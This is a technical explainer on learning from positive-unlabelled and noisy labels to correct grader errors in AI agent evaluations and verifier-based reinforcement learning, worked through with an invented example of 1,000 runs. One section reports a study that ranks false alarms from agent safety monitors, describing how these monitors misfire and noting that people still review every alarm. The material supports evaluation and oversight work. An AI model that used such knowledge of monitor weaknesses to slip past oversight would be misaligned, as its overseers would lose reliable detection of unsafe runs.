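An evaluator who doesn't know the class prior can compare classifiers by $r^2/q$, which equals precision times recall divided by the class prior. The score is high only when both precision and recall are high. Here it is 1.03. Because it can exceed one, it is useful mainly for comparing classifiers.

Wang and colleagues examined two measures for choosing a classifier's settings with only positive and unlabelled data. For a single sample, proxy accuracy is $2\pi r + (1-q)$, and subtracting $\pi$ gives the true accuracy. For the classifier above, that is 1.12 + 0.38 − 0.70 = 0.80, or 80%, which matches the 560 successes and 240 genuine failures it classifies correctly.

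Their other measure is based on the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. The proxy version compares a random recorded pass with a random recorded failure. A quarter of the recorded failures in the invented example are really successes, so even a perfect classifier would have a proxy AUC of only 87.5%. However, the better of two classifiers still has the higher proxy AUC on average, and the evaluator can calculate it without the class prior. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows that knowing the class prior is enough to correct the measured curve.

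An evaluator who wants to rank failures for review can use proxy AUC, but one who wants a yes-or-no decision should use proxy accuracy. When Wang and colleagues tuned a method called P3MIX-E by proxy AUC on CIFAR-10, its true AUC was 92.6% but its accuracy was 50%. The method ranked the photographs well but apparently labelled all of them as positive.

### Recent comparisons of PU methods

Wang and colleagues found that researchers often choose a method's settings using held-out data that contains true negatives, which a real user wouldn't have. To see how much this helps, they tuned 17 methods on two photograph collections and two smaller datasets, once with true labels and once with each proxy measure. Most methods lost only a point or two without true labels, but Holistic-PU fell from 81.8% on CIFAR-10 to 50.2% with proxy accuracy, no better than guessing.

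No method was the most accurate on every test. Dist-PU, with the correction for the single sample, was the most accurate on one division of CIFAR-10 at 87.1%, but it scored 72.0% on a test with larger photographs, almost seven points behind the best method. With the same correction, the unbiased method from 2015 came within about a point of Dist-PU on the first test. It is also far simpler, which makes it a reasonable starting point.

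Methods that let the label frequency vary with the features can be less accurate and slower to train when the frequency is in fact constant. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, compared one such method with a SCAR method, which assumes a constant frequency, on seven datasets where every positive had a 50% chance of being labelled. The SCAR method was more accurate on four datasets, less accurate on two and tied on one. It also trained about 3 to 14 times faster.

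*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) is a useful example of test design. It compares its method with eight others and uses the estimated risk on positive and unlabelled validation data to decide when to stop training, so this step needs no true negatives. One of the comparison methods treats all unlabelled cases as negative. Any evaluator should include this baseline, because a positive-unlabelled method that can't beat it isn't worth the extra assumptions.

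*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) includes the same kind of baseline and also trains classifiers on the true labels, which shows how much accuracy is lost when labels are missing. It covers 14 datasets in which one class is much rarer than the other, as happens on benchmarks that models almost always pass or almost always fail. In the SCAR tests, a method called iFPU slightly outperformed three similar methods.

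Wang and colleagues created their PU datasets by hiding the labels of randomly chosen positives, so SCAR held by design. A real grader may miss some kinds of success far more often than others, which would make both the classifier and the proxies wrong. The evaluator can detect this only by having a sample of recorded failures checked. In the invented example, reviewers checking 100 randomly chosen recorded failures would find about 25 successes. If the classifier's recall on missed successes is near 80%, that is enough to estimate it to within roughly 16 percentage points. The evaluator has to keep the checked runs out of training, or the test will make the classifier look better than it is.

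## When the confirmed examples are not typical

Most of the PU methods described so far assume SCAR, which means that every true success is equally likely to be recorded as a pass. Graders that reject unexpected methods, as on CORE-Bench, violate this assumption. The recorded passes then overrepresent the kinds of success that the grader accepts, and a classifier trained on them produces biased estimates of success.

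### Successes that never get a pass

The worst case is a flawed test that rejects every correct solution to a task. Suppose the 1,000 runs in the invented example are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and all 100 spurious failures come from 12 tasks with such tests.

| Invented example | 88 sound tasks | 12 flawed tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Spurious failures | 0 | 100 | 100 |
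| Genuine failures | 280 | 20 | 300 |
| Successes estimated under SCAR | 700 | 0 | 700 |

A classifier can often distinguish the tasks, for example from the names of the files that a patch changes. It then estimates a recorded pass rate $g(x)$ of zero for the 12 flawed tasks, because no run on them is recorded as a pass. Dividing zero by the label frequency of 6/7 still gives zero, so the PU model scores all 120 failures on these tasks as genuine. On the sound tasks, the same division turns 600 passes into 700 estimated successes, so the model wrongly attributes 100 of the agent's own failures to grader error. The total of 700 is correct, so an evaluator who compares only totals would miss the error.

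A formula in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* shows why weighting can't fix this. Let $e(x)$ be the chance that a success with features $x$ gets a recorded pass, which statisticians call the propensity score. Then

$$p(x \mid \text{recorded pass}) = \frac{e(x)}{c}\; p(x \mid \text{success}).$$

On the sound tasks $e(x)$ is 1, so their share of the passes is 7/6 of their share of all successes. None of the 100 successes on the flawed tasks is recorded as a pass, because $e(x)$ is 0 there. Reweighting only multiplies existing passes, so it cannot recover those successes.

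Leaving out the features that identify the task changes the classifier's estimates but doesn't make them reliable. Suppose the classifier uses only whether the agent's own tests passed, and this feature is equally informative on sound and flawed tasks. The classifier then gives every recorded failure with passing tests a 57% chance of being spurious, as in the previous section. The actual share is 95% on the flawed tasks (80 of 84) and zero on the sound ones (0 of 56). The 57% is correct on average only because the agent's tests happen to pass as often for successes on flawed tasks as for successes on sound ones. The recorded labels can't be used to check this, because no attempts at the flawed tasks were recorded as passes.

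A sound task that is too hard for the agent produces the same labels, ten failures and no passes. Someone has to read the attempts to tell a hard task from a flawed one. This need not take long, because a test that rejects every correct solution affects all the attempts at its task in the same way. In the invented example, five-sixths of the attempts at the flawed tasks are correct, so reviewers who read two random attempts at each task would almost always find a correct one. The evaluator doesn't know in advance which 12 tasks are flawed, but can start with the tasks that have no passes.

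### Weighting successes by their chance of a pass

Weighting helps when every kind of success has some chance of a pass. The selected at random (SAR) assumption allows that chance to vary with a run's observed features, as long as successes with the same features all have the same chance. Bekker and colleagues start from the fact that if successes of some kind have a chance $e$ of a pass (their propensity), each recorded pass of that kind stands for $1/e$ successes, of which $1/e - 1$ did not get a pass.

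Suppose instead that the 100 spurious failures in the invented example occur because the grader passes 95% of the successes that take a familiar approach but only 62.5% of those that take an unusual one.

| Invented example | Familiar approach | Unusual approach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True successes | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Recorded passes | 475 | 125 | 600 |
| Recorded failures | 205 | 195 | 400 |
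| Actual share of recorded failures that are spurious | 12% | 38% | 25% |
| Share estimated under SCAR | 39% | 11% | 25% |

SCAR gives every pass the same weight of 7/6, and the resulting estimates are almost the reverse of the truth. An evaluator who used them to decide which failures to review first would send reviewers to the wrong group. Weighting each pass by the inverse of its propensity gives the correct numbers of successes, 475/0.95 = 500 and 125/0.625 = 200.

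The same weights work for training a classifier. Bekker and colleagues use the unbiased PU risk from the previous section, with the run's own propensity $e_i$ in place of the constant $c$:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s_i\left(\frac{1}{e_i}L_i^{+} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{e_i}\Big)L_i^{-}\right) + (1-s_i)\,L_i^{-}\right].$$

As before, $s_i$ is 1 for a recorded pass, and $L_i^+$ and $L_i^-$ are the losses if the run is a success or a genuine failure. A true success gets a pass with probability $e$, so on average it contributes

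$$e\left(\frac{1}{e}L^{+} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{e}\Big)L^{-}\right) + (1-e)L^{-} = L^{+},$$

which is exactly what it would contribute if its label were correct. A genuine failure always contributes $L^-$.

Researchers in causal inference have long used a simpler version that keeps only the labelled cases and weights each one by the inverse of its propensity. That version fails on PU data because genuine failures never get a confirmed label, so the weighted sample would contain none of them. The negative weights compensate for their absence.

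A few runs with small propensities can dominate the result. For example, a pass with a propensity of 5% counts as 20 successes and −19 failures.

Errors in the propensities also distort the estimate. If the evaluator puts the propensity of unusual solutions at 50% instead of 62.5%, the 125 passes count as 250 successes rather than 200. At 75%, they count as 167. The underestimate distorts the count more than an overestimate of the same size. Errors in the propensities of genuine failures have no effect, since the formula uses propensities only for runs with a pass.

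### Estimating the chance of a pass

An evaluator can sometimes measure the propensities directly, for instance by running independently written solutions of each kind through the grader. Otherwise, they have to estimate the propensities from the same labels used to train the classifier. This raises the same problem as estimating the class prior, because a group with few passes may have had few successes or many that the grader missed.

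*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) avoids this problem by assuming that the propensity depends on only some of the features and that the researcher knows which. In the table above, it depends only on whether the approach is familiar. SCAR then holds within each group of runs that have the same values for those features, and the evaluator can estimate a separate label frequency for each group.

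Every group also needs one of the extra assumptions from the previous section, such as a recognisable set of runs that are certain to be successes. In Bekker and Davis's example of sorting web pages into commercial and non-commercial ones, any page with a "buy" button is commercial, whatever tags the labeller saw. In a coding evaluation, a second test suite that only correct patches can pass might serve the same purpose.

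Splitting the data into groups wastes information and doesn't work for continuous features, such as the length of a patch. Bekker and Davis therefore fit the classifier and the propensities together, in a method called SAR-EM:

1. Start with a classifier and a single label frequency, as under SCAR.
2. For each recorded failure, calculate the chance that it is a hidden success. If the classifier gives a run a chance $f$ of success and a success of that kind has a propensity of $e$, this is $f(1-e)/(1-fe)$.
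3. Retrain the classifier, counting each recorded failure partly as a success and partly as a genuine failure.
4. Retrain the propensity model to predict which of the likely successes got a pass.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the propensities stop changing.

With $f$ at 70% and $e$ at 62.5%, for example, a recorded failure has a 47% chance of being a hidden success.

A poor solution can fit the labels perfectly by setting every propensity to 100% and having the classifier predict the recorded label. Bekker and Davis prevent this by shrinking the propensities slightly in step 2 of every round, which makes the classifier more likely to identify hidden successes.

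In later work, Bekker and colleagues tested SAR-EM on eight datasets. They added artificial features that gave each positive a 20–80% chance of being labelled, then hid the other labels. SAR-EM ranked cases significantly better than two SCAR methods, and better than a naive method that treats every unlabelled case as negative. The naive method sometimes beat the SCAR methods. A SCAR method is designed to predict the right number of positives, but if it predicts them in the wrong part of the data, it produces false positives as well as false negatives.

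The researchers gave SAR-EM the features that controlled the labelling, which an evaluator may not know. They also describe the estimated propensities as very accurate, with a mean squared error below 0.1 on seven of the eight datasets. That threshold is not demanding, because the true values lay between 20% and 80%, so a constant guess of 50% would have had an error of at most 0.09. Many of the errors were close to zero, which is better evidence of accuracy.

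The SAR assumption fails when labelling depends on something the dataset doesn't contain. Teisseyre and colleagues say that modelling is then impossible until the missing variables are available. For example, suppose a human grader passed solutions more readily in the morning and nobody recorded the time. If the type of solution also varied with the time of day, no weighting by the recorded features could remove the effect of that link.

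### Testing whether SCAR holds

SAR methods take longer to train and can be less accurate when the label frequency is constant, so it is useful to know in advance whether SCAR is a reasonable assumption. Teisseyre and colleagues designed a test for this in 2024. Under SCAR, the recorded passes are a random sample of all successes, so their features should have the same distribution as those of all successes. However, nobody knows which runs make up the full set of successes.

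Applied to the invented example, the test works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to separate recorded passes from recorded failures.
2. With a class prior of 70%, there should be 700 successes. Add the 100 recorded failures that look most like passes to the 600 passes, and treat these 700 runs as the successes.
3. Give each of the 700 a pass at random with probability 6/7, and measure how much the features of these random passes differ from those of the whole group. Repeat this several hundred times.
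4. Measure the same difference for the actual passes. If it is larger than in nearly all of the random draws, reject SCAR.

The researchers recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic over three other ways to measure the difference. It compares the distribution of each feature separately and adds up the largest gap for each feature. It kept false rejections within the intended 5% on all seven real datasets, while two of the alternatives exceeded that rate on some of them.

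The test's ability to detect a violation of SCAR varied widely. When labelling depended moderately on a single feature, the test rejected SCAR in every trial on a dataset of banknotes but in only 24% of trials on a breast cancer dataset. A failure to reject SCAR is therefore weak evidence that it holds. Wrongly accepting SCAR is also more harmful than wrongly rejecting it, because a SAR method still works if the label frequency is constant, but a SCAR method can go badly wrong if the frequency varies.

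The test needs the class prior, which is hard to estimate without a checked sample when SCAR is in doubt. If the evaluator sets the prior too high, genuine failures end up among the supposed successes, and the test often rejects SCAR when it is true.

A more basic limitation is that step 2 finds hidden successes by their resemblance to passes. A classifier that recognises the tasks puts runs from the 12 flawed ones at the bottom of the ranking. The 100 added runs would then all come from sound tasks, as the passes do, and the comparison would not reveal that a whole group of successes is missing.

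### Splitting the successes into subgroups

Kumar and Lambert (2023), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, estimate how many positives are hidden in an unlabelled pool when some kinds of positive are more likely to be labelled than others. They call any departure from SCAR "selected not at random". Bekker and colleagues use that name only for labelling that the observed features can't explain, so a dataset they call SAR can be "not at random" in Kumar and Lambert's terms.

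Their method builds on a simpler one for SCAR data. Let $\alpha$ be the share of positives in the unlabelled pool, and let $f_p$ and $f_u$ be the distributions of a classifier's scores among confirmed positives and in the pool. Positives can't contribute more to the pool at any score than the pool contains, so

$$\alpha f_p(x) \le f_u(x).$$

The SCAR method raises $\alpha$ until the two sides meet somewhere, and takes that value as its estimate.

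If one kind of positive is common among the confirmed cases but rare in the pool, it stops $\alpha$ from rising to the true share. In the example of familiar and unusual solutions, familiar ones make up 79% of the recorded passes, but hidden familiar successes make up only 6.25% of the recorded failures. Even if the features separated successes from genuine failures perfectly, the estimate would stop at 6.25/79, or about 8%, although the true share is 25%.

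PULSNAR avoids this by dividing the confirmed positives into clusters. It trains a classifier to separate confirmed from unlabelled cases, then groups the confirmed positives by the features that most influenced the classifier. It estimates $\alpha$ separately for each cluster, using the whole unlabelled pool each time, and adds the estimates. In the invented example, that would give 6.25% for familiar solutions and 18.75% for unusual ones, which add up to the correct 25%.

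PULSNAR assumes that all confirmed positives are correct, that positives within a cluster were equally likely to be labeled, and that the clusters are distinct. If two clusters are nearly identical, it counts the same hidden positives twice. Its rule for choosing the number of clusters always returns at least two, so it can double-count even when SCAR holds and one cluster would be enough. Kumar and Lambert therefore say that users need to know whether SCAR holds for their data.

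They also assume that every hidden positive resembles a confirmed one, and warn that the method may underestimate $\alpha$ if this is false. Successes on the 12 flawed tasks could break this assumption. Any that don't resemble a recorded pass belong to no cluster and add nothing to the total.

The main simulations were designed to meet this assumption. Each dataset had five kinds of positive, with 400 confirmed cases of each, but in the unlabelled pool each kind was twice as common as the one before. PULSNAR's estimates were close to the truth whether positives made up 1% or 50% of the pool, while the SCAR methods were often far off. Kumar and Lambert also report that PULSNAR worked on medical records in which doctors had not coded cases of self-harm, and that a review of patients' charts confirmed the estimate. This result is more convincing than a simulation because the researchers did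 not choose how the labels went missing.

### False alarms from agent safety monitors

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) applies PU learning to a problem close to that of ambiguous failures. Safety monitors are models that read an agent's run and raise an alarm if it looks unsafe. Many alarms are false, and people have to read each one to find out. The method is meant to put the false alarms at the front of the queue. Safe behaviour is the positive class, so a false alarm is a positive that the monitor recorded as a negative.

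They combined two benchmarks of agent runs with four small monitors of 2 to 4 billion parameters:

| Benchmark and monitor | Alarms to rank | False alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench, AgentDoG 1.5 | 56 | 30 | 53.6% |
| ATBench, Granite Guardian | 76 | 44 | 57.9% |
| TraceSafe, AgentDoG | 269 | 122 | 45.4% |
| TraceSafe, StepGuard | 109 | 43 | 39.4% |
| Total | 510 | 239 | 46.9% |

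These shares depend on a benchmark's mix of safe and unsafe runs. If unsafe runs are much rarer in ordinary use, a larger share of the same monitors' alarms would be false there.

For each combination, the researchers had 40 runs that they knew to be safe and several hundred unlabelled alarms. The monitor had accepted all 40, so a safe run that triggered an alarm had no chance of being among them. This is the same zero propensity as on the flawed tasks. The researchers want to find the safe runs that triggered alarms, but a classifier that simply learns what the 40 runs have in common may repeat the monitor's mistakes.

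The method works with the monitor's internal representation of each run, which is a long list of numbers, and with a similar representation of the task. It has four main steps:

1. **Move the safe examples towards the alarms.** The researchers train a classifier to separate the known safe runs from the alarms. Its boundary shows where the monitor begins to object, which isn't necessarily where behaviour becomes unsafe. They create a version of each safe run shifted to that boundary, and give it more weight when the shift is small.
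2. **Go easy on plausible false alarms.** Ordinary training pushes the score of every alarm below the scores of the safe examples. The method pushes less hard on alarms that are near the boundary or already have high scores.
3. **Combine several models.** Models with different random starting points put the alarms in different orders. The researchers train three, take each alarm's median position, and train one final model partly to reproduce that order. The order has less influence if the models disagree.
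4. **Adjust the queue.** The method groups similar runs and moves alarms up or down according to how well the safe examples in their group, or in a broader group, support them. It makes larger adjustments where it expects the three models to agree.

These steps use the features of the alarms in the queue but not their safety labels. Each new batch therefore needs a new fit, which took under three minutes on one NVIDIA H200 once the features were available.

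The method both reweights the 40 runs and extrapolates from them. It assumes that safe runs just inside the monitor's boundary resemble safe runs just outside it, which seems reasonable for borderline cases. The method helps little with a safe run that the monitor flags for a reason unrelated to anything in the accepted runs.

### How well the ranking worked

The main measure is average precision, which is high when false alarms are concentrated near the front of the queue. A random order would score about 49, the average percentage of alarms that are false. The table also shows how many false alarms reviewers would find if they read the first 5% (27 alarms) or 20% (104 alarms) of each queue. Some counts are fractions because the researchers averaged three training runs.

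| Order of the queue | Average precision | False alarms in first 27 | False alarms in first 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (calculated) | 49 | 12.6 | 48.9 |
| Monitor's own score | 53.4 | 12.0 | 50.0 |
| Non-negative PU | 53.4 | 12.7 | 52.3 |
| SAR-EM | 54.1 | 12.0 | 52.0 |
| One-class model of the 40 safe runs | 57.7 | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 57.8 | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| PULDA, the best existing PU method | 59.2 | 17.0 | 53.3 |
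| Yan and colleagues' method | 64.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 |

Non-negative PU did no better than the monitor's own score, and in the first 27 alarms it did no better than chance. SAR-EM, which is designed for biased labelling, was hardly any better. Both results make sense when the hidden positives could not have been labelled. The one-class model trains only on the 40 safe runs, yet it beat six of the eight existing PU methods in the study. An evaluator should try a method this simple before a more complicated one.

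The new method's advantage comes from several sources. A basic version scored 58.4. The two steps that deal with the mismatch between safe examples and false alarms raised the score to 60.4, combining models raised it to 61.9, and adjusting the queue raised it to 64.4. The average precision also rose with more safe examples, from 59.3 with 10 to 66.5 with 80.

The older methods may have been at a disadvantage. Several of them need the share of positives in the unlabelled pool as an input. The published sensitivity tests suggest the researchers set it to between 1% and 2.4%, then tried values up to eight times as high. The true shares among the ranked alarms were 39–58%, far above that range. Non-negative PU's score barely changed across the values tested, so the correct share might not have helped it much, but the study doesn't show this.

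The comparison with a language model judge is also limited. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and it judged each run without examples of safe behaviour. Even so, it found one more false alarm in the first 27 than PULDA did. A much stronger judge might do better than the PU method, and having it read 510 runs would not take much work. Yan and colleagues did not test one, so their results don't show that PU learning beats asking a good model to reread the alarms.

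A gain of under six alarms in the first 27 could partly be luck, and the three training runs don't rule this out because they all ranked the same 510 alarms. A larger test on a third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, gives firmer evidence. Two monitors raised 4,054 alarms, of which 638 (16%) were false. The method's average precision was 28.7, compared with 24.4 for PULDA and 17.0 for the monitors' own scores. The 95% interval for the gain over PULDA was 3.1 to 5.6 points. In the first 5% of the queue (about 203 alarms), the method found 94 false alarms and PULDA found 66.

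More than half of the 638 false alarms (329) came from one category, unsafe information and misinformation, where 54% of the 606 alarms were false. Reviewers who read that category's alarms in random order would expect about 110 false ones in the first 203, more than the method found. They would first need to know that the category was unreliable, but checking 20 or 30 random alarms from each category would probably have revealed this. The method also helps within categories, since it ranked alarms better than PULDA in each of the six that the researchers examined.

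### What a ranked queue can be used for

The results support using the ranking to decide which alarms people read first, but not relabelling the highest-ranked alarms as safe. In the main test, about four of the first 27 alarms were genuine. In the larger test, about 109 of the first 203 were genuine, so dismissing them automatically would have discarded more real warnings than false ones. Yan and colleagues keep every alarm active until a person has reviewed it, and say that a high-ranked alarm is "not certified safe".

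Overall, the method separates false alarms from genuine ones only weakly. In the main test, it ranked a randomly chosen false alarm ahead of a randomly chosen genuine one about 62% of the time, where chance would be 50%. It is better at picking out a small group of likely false alarms than at sorting the whole queue.

Reading likely false alarms first makes sense for a team that wants to learn what confuses its monitor or collect safe examples for retraining it. A team that needs to catch harmful runs quickly would want to reverse the queue, but the study doesn't report how many genuine alarms reviewers would find among those ranked least likely to be false.

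An evaluator could try the same approach on a capability test to find successes that the grader missed, using recorded passes in place of the accepted runs and recorded failures in place of the alarms. However, the failures at the front of the queue couldn't be used to estimate the grader's error rate. In the main test, 84% of the first 27 alarms were false, compared with 47% of all 510.

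## Training on labels that err in both directions

PU learning corrects for successes recorded as failures, but not for failures recorded as successes. If evaluators can estimate how often the grader makes each kind of error, they can train a classifier on the recorded labels and correct for both.

The error rates fit into a noise matrix, which gives the chance of each recorded label for each true outcome. Let $\rho_1$ be the share of true successes that the grader records as failures, and $\rho_0$ the share of genuine failures that it records as passes:

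$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\rho_1 & \rho_1 \\ \rho_0 & 1-\rho_0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row of the matrix is for true successes and the bottom row for genuine failures. The left column is for recorded passes and the right column for recorded failures. In the invented example of 1,000 runs, the top row is 6/7 and 1/7, and the bottom row is 0 and 1. The matrix extends SCAR to both outcomes, so all genuine failures are also equally likely to be mislabeled.

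### Correcting the loss

As before, $L^+$ and $L^-$ are the losses if a run is a success or a genuine failure. The evaluator needs one loss for recorded passes, $\tilde L^+$, and one for recorded failures, $\tilde L^-$, that average out to the true loss over the grader's errors:

$$(1-\rho_1)\tilde L^+ + \rho_1 \tilde L^- = L^+, \qquad \rho_0 \tilde L^+ + (1-\rho_0)\tilde L^- = L^-.$$

Solving the two equations gives

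$$\tilde L^+ = \frac{(1-\rho_0)L^+ - \rho_1 L^-}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}, \qquad \tilde L^- = \frac{(1-\rho_1)L^- - \rho_0 L^+}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

*Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), presents this corrected loss and proves that minimising it on noisy labels leads, with enough data, to nearly the best classifier available on clean ones, provided that $\rho_0 + \rho_1 < 1$. The loss's denominator, $1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1$, is Youden's J, as in the Rogan–Gladen correction, and the guarantee weakens as J approaches zero.

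With $\rho_1 = 1/7$ and $\rho_0 = 0$, the formulas become

$$\tilde L^+ = \tfrac{7}{6}L^+ - \tfrac{1}{6}L^-, \qquad \tilde L^- = L^-.$$

These weights match those in PU learning with a label frequency of 6/7, so PU learning under SCAR is the special case with no false passes.

If the grader in the invented example also passes 15 of the 300 genuine failures, $\rho_0$ is 5% and the dataset has 615 passes and 385 failures. A recorded pass counts as 1.177 successes and −0.177 failures, and a recorded failure counts as 1.062 failures and −0.062 successes. These weights add up to the correct 700 successes and 300 failures. PU learning with the same label frequency would count 717.5 successes.

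Negative weights cause the same overfitting in large networks that led to the non-negative PU risk. Natarajan and colleagues also give a version without negative weights, in which recorded passes get a weight of $(1+\rho_1-\rho_0)/2$ and recorded failures a weight of $(1-\rho_1+\rho_0)/2$. With the invented example's original error rates, these are 4/7 and 3/7. The classifier then predicts success whenever the chance of a recorded pass exceeds 43%, rather than 50%. This version is suited to yes-or-no decisions and doesn't estimate the probability that a run succeeded.

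### Correcting the predictions instead

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the corrected loss to any number of classes by multiplying the losses by the inverse of $T$. They call this the backward correction, because it undoes the noise. Their forward correction leaves the labels alone and adds the noise to the classifier's predictions. If the classifier gives a run a chance $f$ of success, the chance of a recorded pass should be

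$$(1-\rho_1)f + \rho_0(1-f),$$

and training compares this number with the recorded label.

In the invented example, one run is recorded as a failure, but the classifier gives it a 99% probability of success. The ordinary logistic loss is 4.6. Under the forward correction, the predicted probability of a recorded failure is 15%, so the loss is only 1.9. The classifier's predictions can therefore contradict some recorded failures with a moderate loss, and the loss is never negative.

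The forward correction usually worked better than the backward correction. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, Patrini and colleagues changed 60% of the labels in five of the ten classes, for example from "truck" to "automobile". A 32-layer network without a correction reached 53.6% accuracy. The backward correction raised this to 74.3% and the forward correction to 87.6%, compared with 90.1% for an ordinary network trained on clean labels. They ran these larger experiments only once, but the differences are big.

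Those scores depended on knowing the true noise matrix. To estimate the matrix from noisy labels, Patrini and colleagues train an ordinary classifier, find the example it most confidently assigns to each class, and use its predictions for those examples as the error rates. This works if those examples certainly belong to their assigned classes. With estimated matrices, the forward correction's score fell to 77.6% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 68.4% to 15.9%, slightly worse than with no correction.

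The estimate would also fail in the invented example if the only feature were whether the agent's own tests passed. Among runs where those tests failed, 31.6% still have a recorded pass. The method would treat every run in that group as a certain failure and estimate the false pass rate at 32%, when it is really zero.

A checked sample avoids this problem, and it may be more useful as training data than for estimating the matrix. Patrini and colleagues had a million clothing photographs with noisy labels and 50,000 with clean ones, which they used to estimate the matrix. The forward correction raised accuracy on the noisy set from 68.9% to 69.8%, but training on the 50,000 clean photographs alone gave 75.2%. Training on the noisy set with the forward correction and then on the clean set gave 80.4%. They didn't try the same sequence without the correction, so its contribution is unknown.

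Forward-corrected classifiers can still memorise wrong labels. *Label Noise* (2023) proposes a lower limit on the training loss, arguing that no classifier can predict random errors, so a very low loss must come from memorising them.

### Confident learning

Another approach is to find the wrong labels and remove them. *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced a popular method for this, which has four steps:

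1. Split the data into several parts. Predict the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others, so that no prediction comes from a classifier that has seen the run's own label.
2. Set a threshold for each label, equal to the average predicted probability of that label among the runs that have it. This allows for a classifier that is more confident about one class than another.
3. Count the runs that are probably mislabelled. A recorded failure is a likely success if its predicted chance of a pass reaches the threshold for passes, and the reverse applies to recorded passes. If a run reaches both thresholds, the more probable label counts. After scaling, these counts also give an estimate of the noise matrix.
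4. Remove the runs whose likely outcome contradicts their label, and train a new classifier on the rest.

This can discard cases that are hard but correctly labelled. In the invented example, a classifier whose only input is whether the agent's own tests passed gives a recorded pass a probability of 77.4% if they passed and 31.6% if they failed. The thresholds are 68% for a pass and 52% for a failure. The method would flag all 140 recorded failures in which the agent's tests passed, 80 of which are actually successes. It would also flag the 120 recorded passes in which the agent's tests failed, all of which are correctly labelled.

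Only 80 of the 260 flagged labels are wrong. After the flagged runs are removed, every remaining pass has passing tests, so the new classifier would learn that runs with failing tests never succeed. Better features would reduce the damage, but the classifier still couldn't distinguish an unusual success with a correct label from an ordinary failure with a wrong one, because it assigns a low probability to both labels. Sending flagged runs to reviewers is safer than deleting them.

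In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used test sets. Crowd workers checked the flagged labels and confirmed that about half (51%) were wrong. From this, the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. These are lower bounds because the workers didn't check the labels that the method hadn't flagged. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, also from 2021, compared confident learning with human judgements on CIFAR-10 and found that the errors it flagged didn't match the ones people recognised.

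Newer audits have found much higher error rates in data for language models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of judgements on individual steps of mathematical solutions. It also describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues collected a model's wrong answers to use as deliberately bad labels, but 16.4% of these "wrong" answers were correct.

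### When the grader supplies the reward

Developers also use graders to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each task several times, the grader gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. A wrong label affects what the model learns, and the model's new behaviour can change how often the grader errs.

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. According to the survey, they reject 7–14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42–65% in general science. Of 226,000 rejected responses, Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% were correct. Rejection rates also depend on a checker's settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

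Model judges, unlike rule-based checkers, tend to err toward false positives. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, Gupta and Joshi report 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for one such judge, compared with no false positives and 10.4% false negatives for a rule-based checker.

### Whether a uniform error rate matters

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

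$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If the grader has the same error rates on every attempt, the average reward for a true outcome $r^*$ (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) is $\rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)r^*$. Subtracting the mean removes $\rho_0$. Dividing by the standard deviation would remove the other factor as well if the errors only rescaled the rewards, but they also add random variation.

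El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the errors leave the average direction of training unchanged and multiply its strength by

$$(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and recorded rewards. With the invented example's error rates, a task that the model solves 70% of the time keeps 80% of its training signal. A task that it solves 5% of the time keeps 92%, and one that it solves 99% of the time only 24%. On a task the model has nearly mastered, most of the recorded failures are the grader's mistakes.

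A uniform error rate thus slows training, and whether it also lowers the final accuracy depends on the setup. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training as a competition between good and bad solutions, in which the good ones eventually win if J is positive and lose if it is negative. The paper confirmed this reversal in an experiment that trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python, with errors deliberately added to the rewards.

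Their prediction of full recovery assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the original model. El Mansouri and colleagues include such a penalty, as many developers do, and prove that a model trained on the weaker signal then settles at a lower accuracy. Real training runs are also limited in length. According to the survey, at a J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards.

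Moderate random errors may hardly matter in training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) flipped 10% of the verdicts on school mathematics problems. Two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the result with exact rewards, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The same errors reduced the attainable gain by 43% when the verdicts were used to select answers. Selection is more sensitive to errors because a single false pass can decide which answer is chosen, while training averages over thousands of verdicts.

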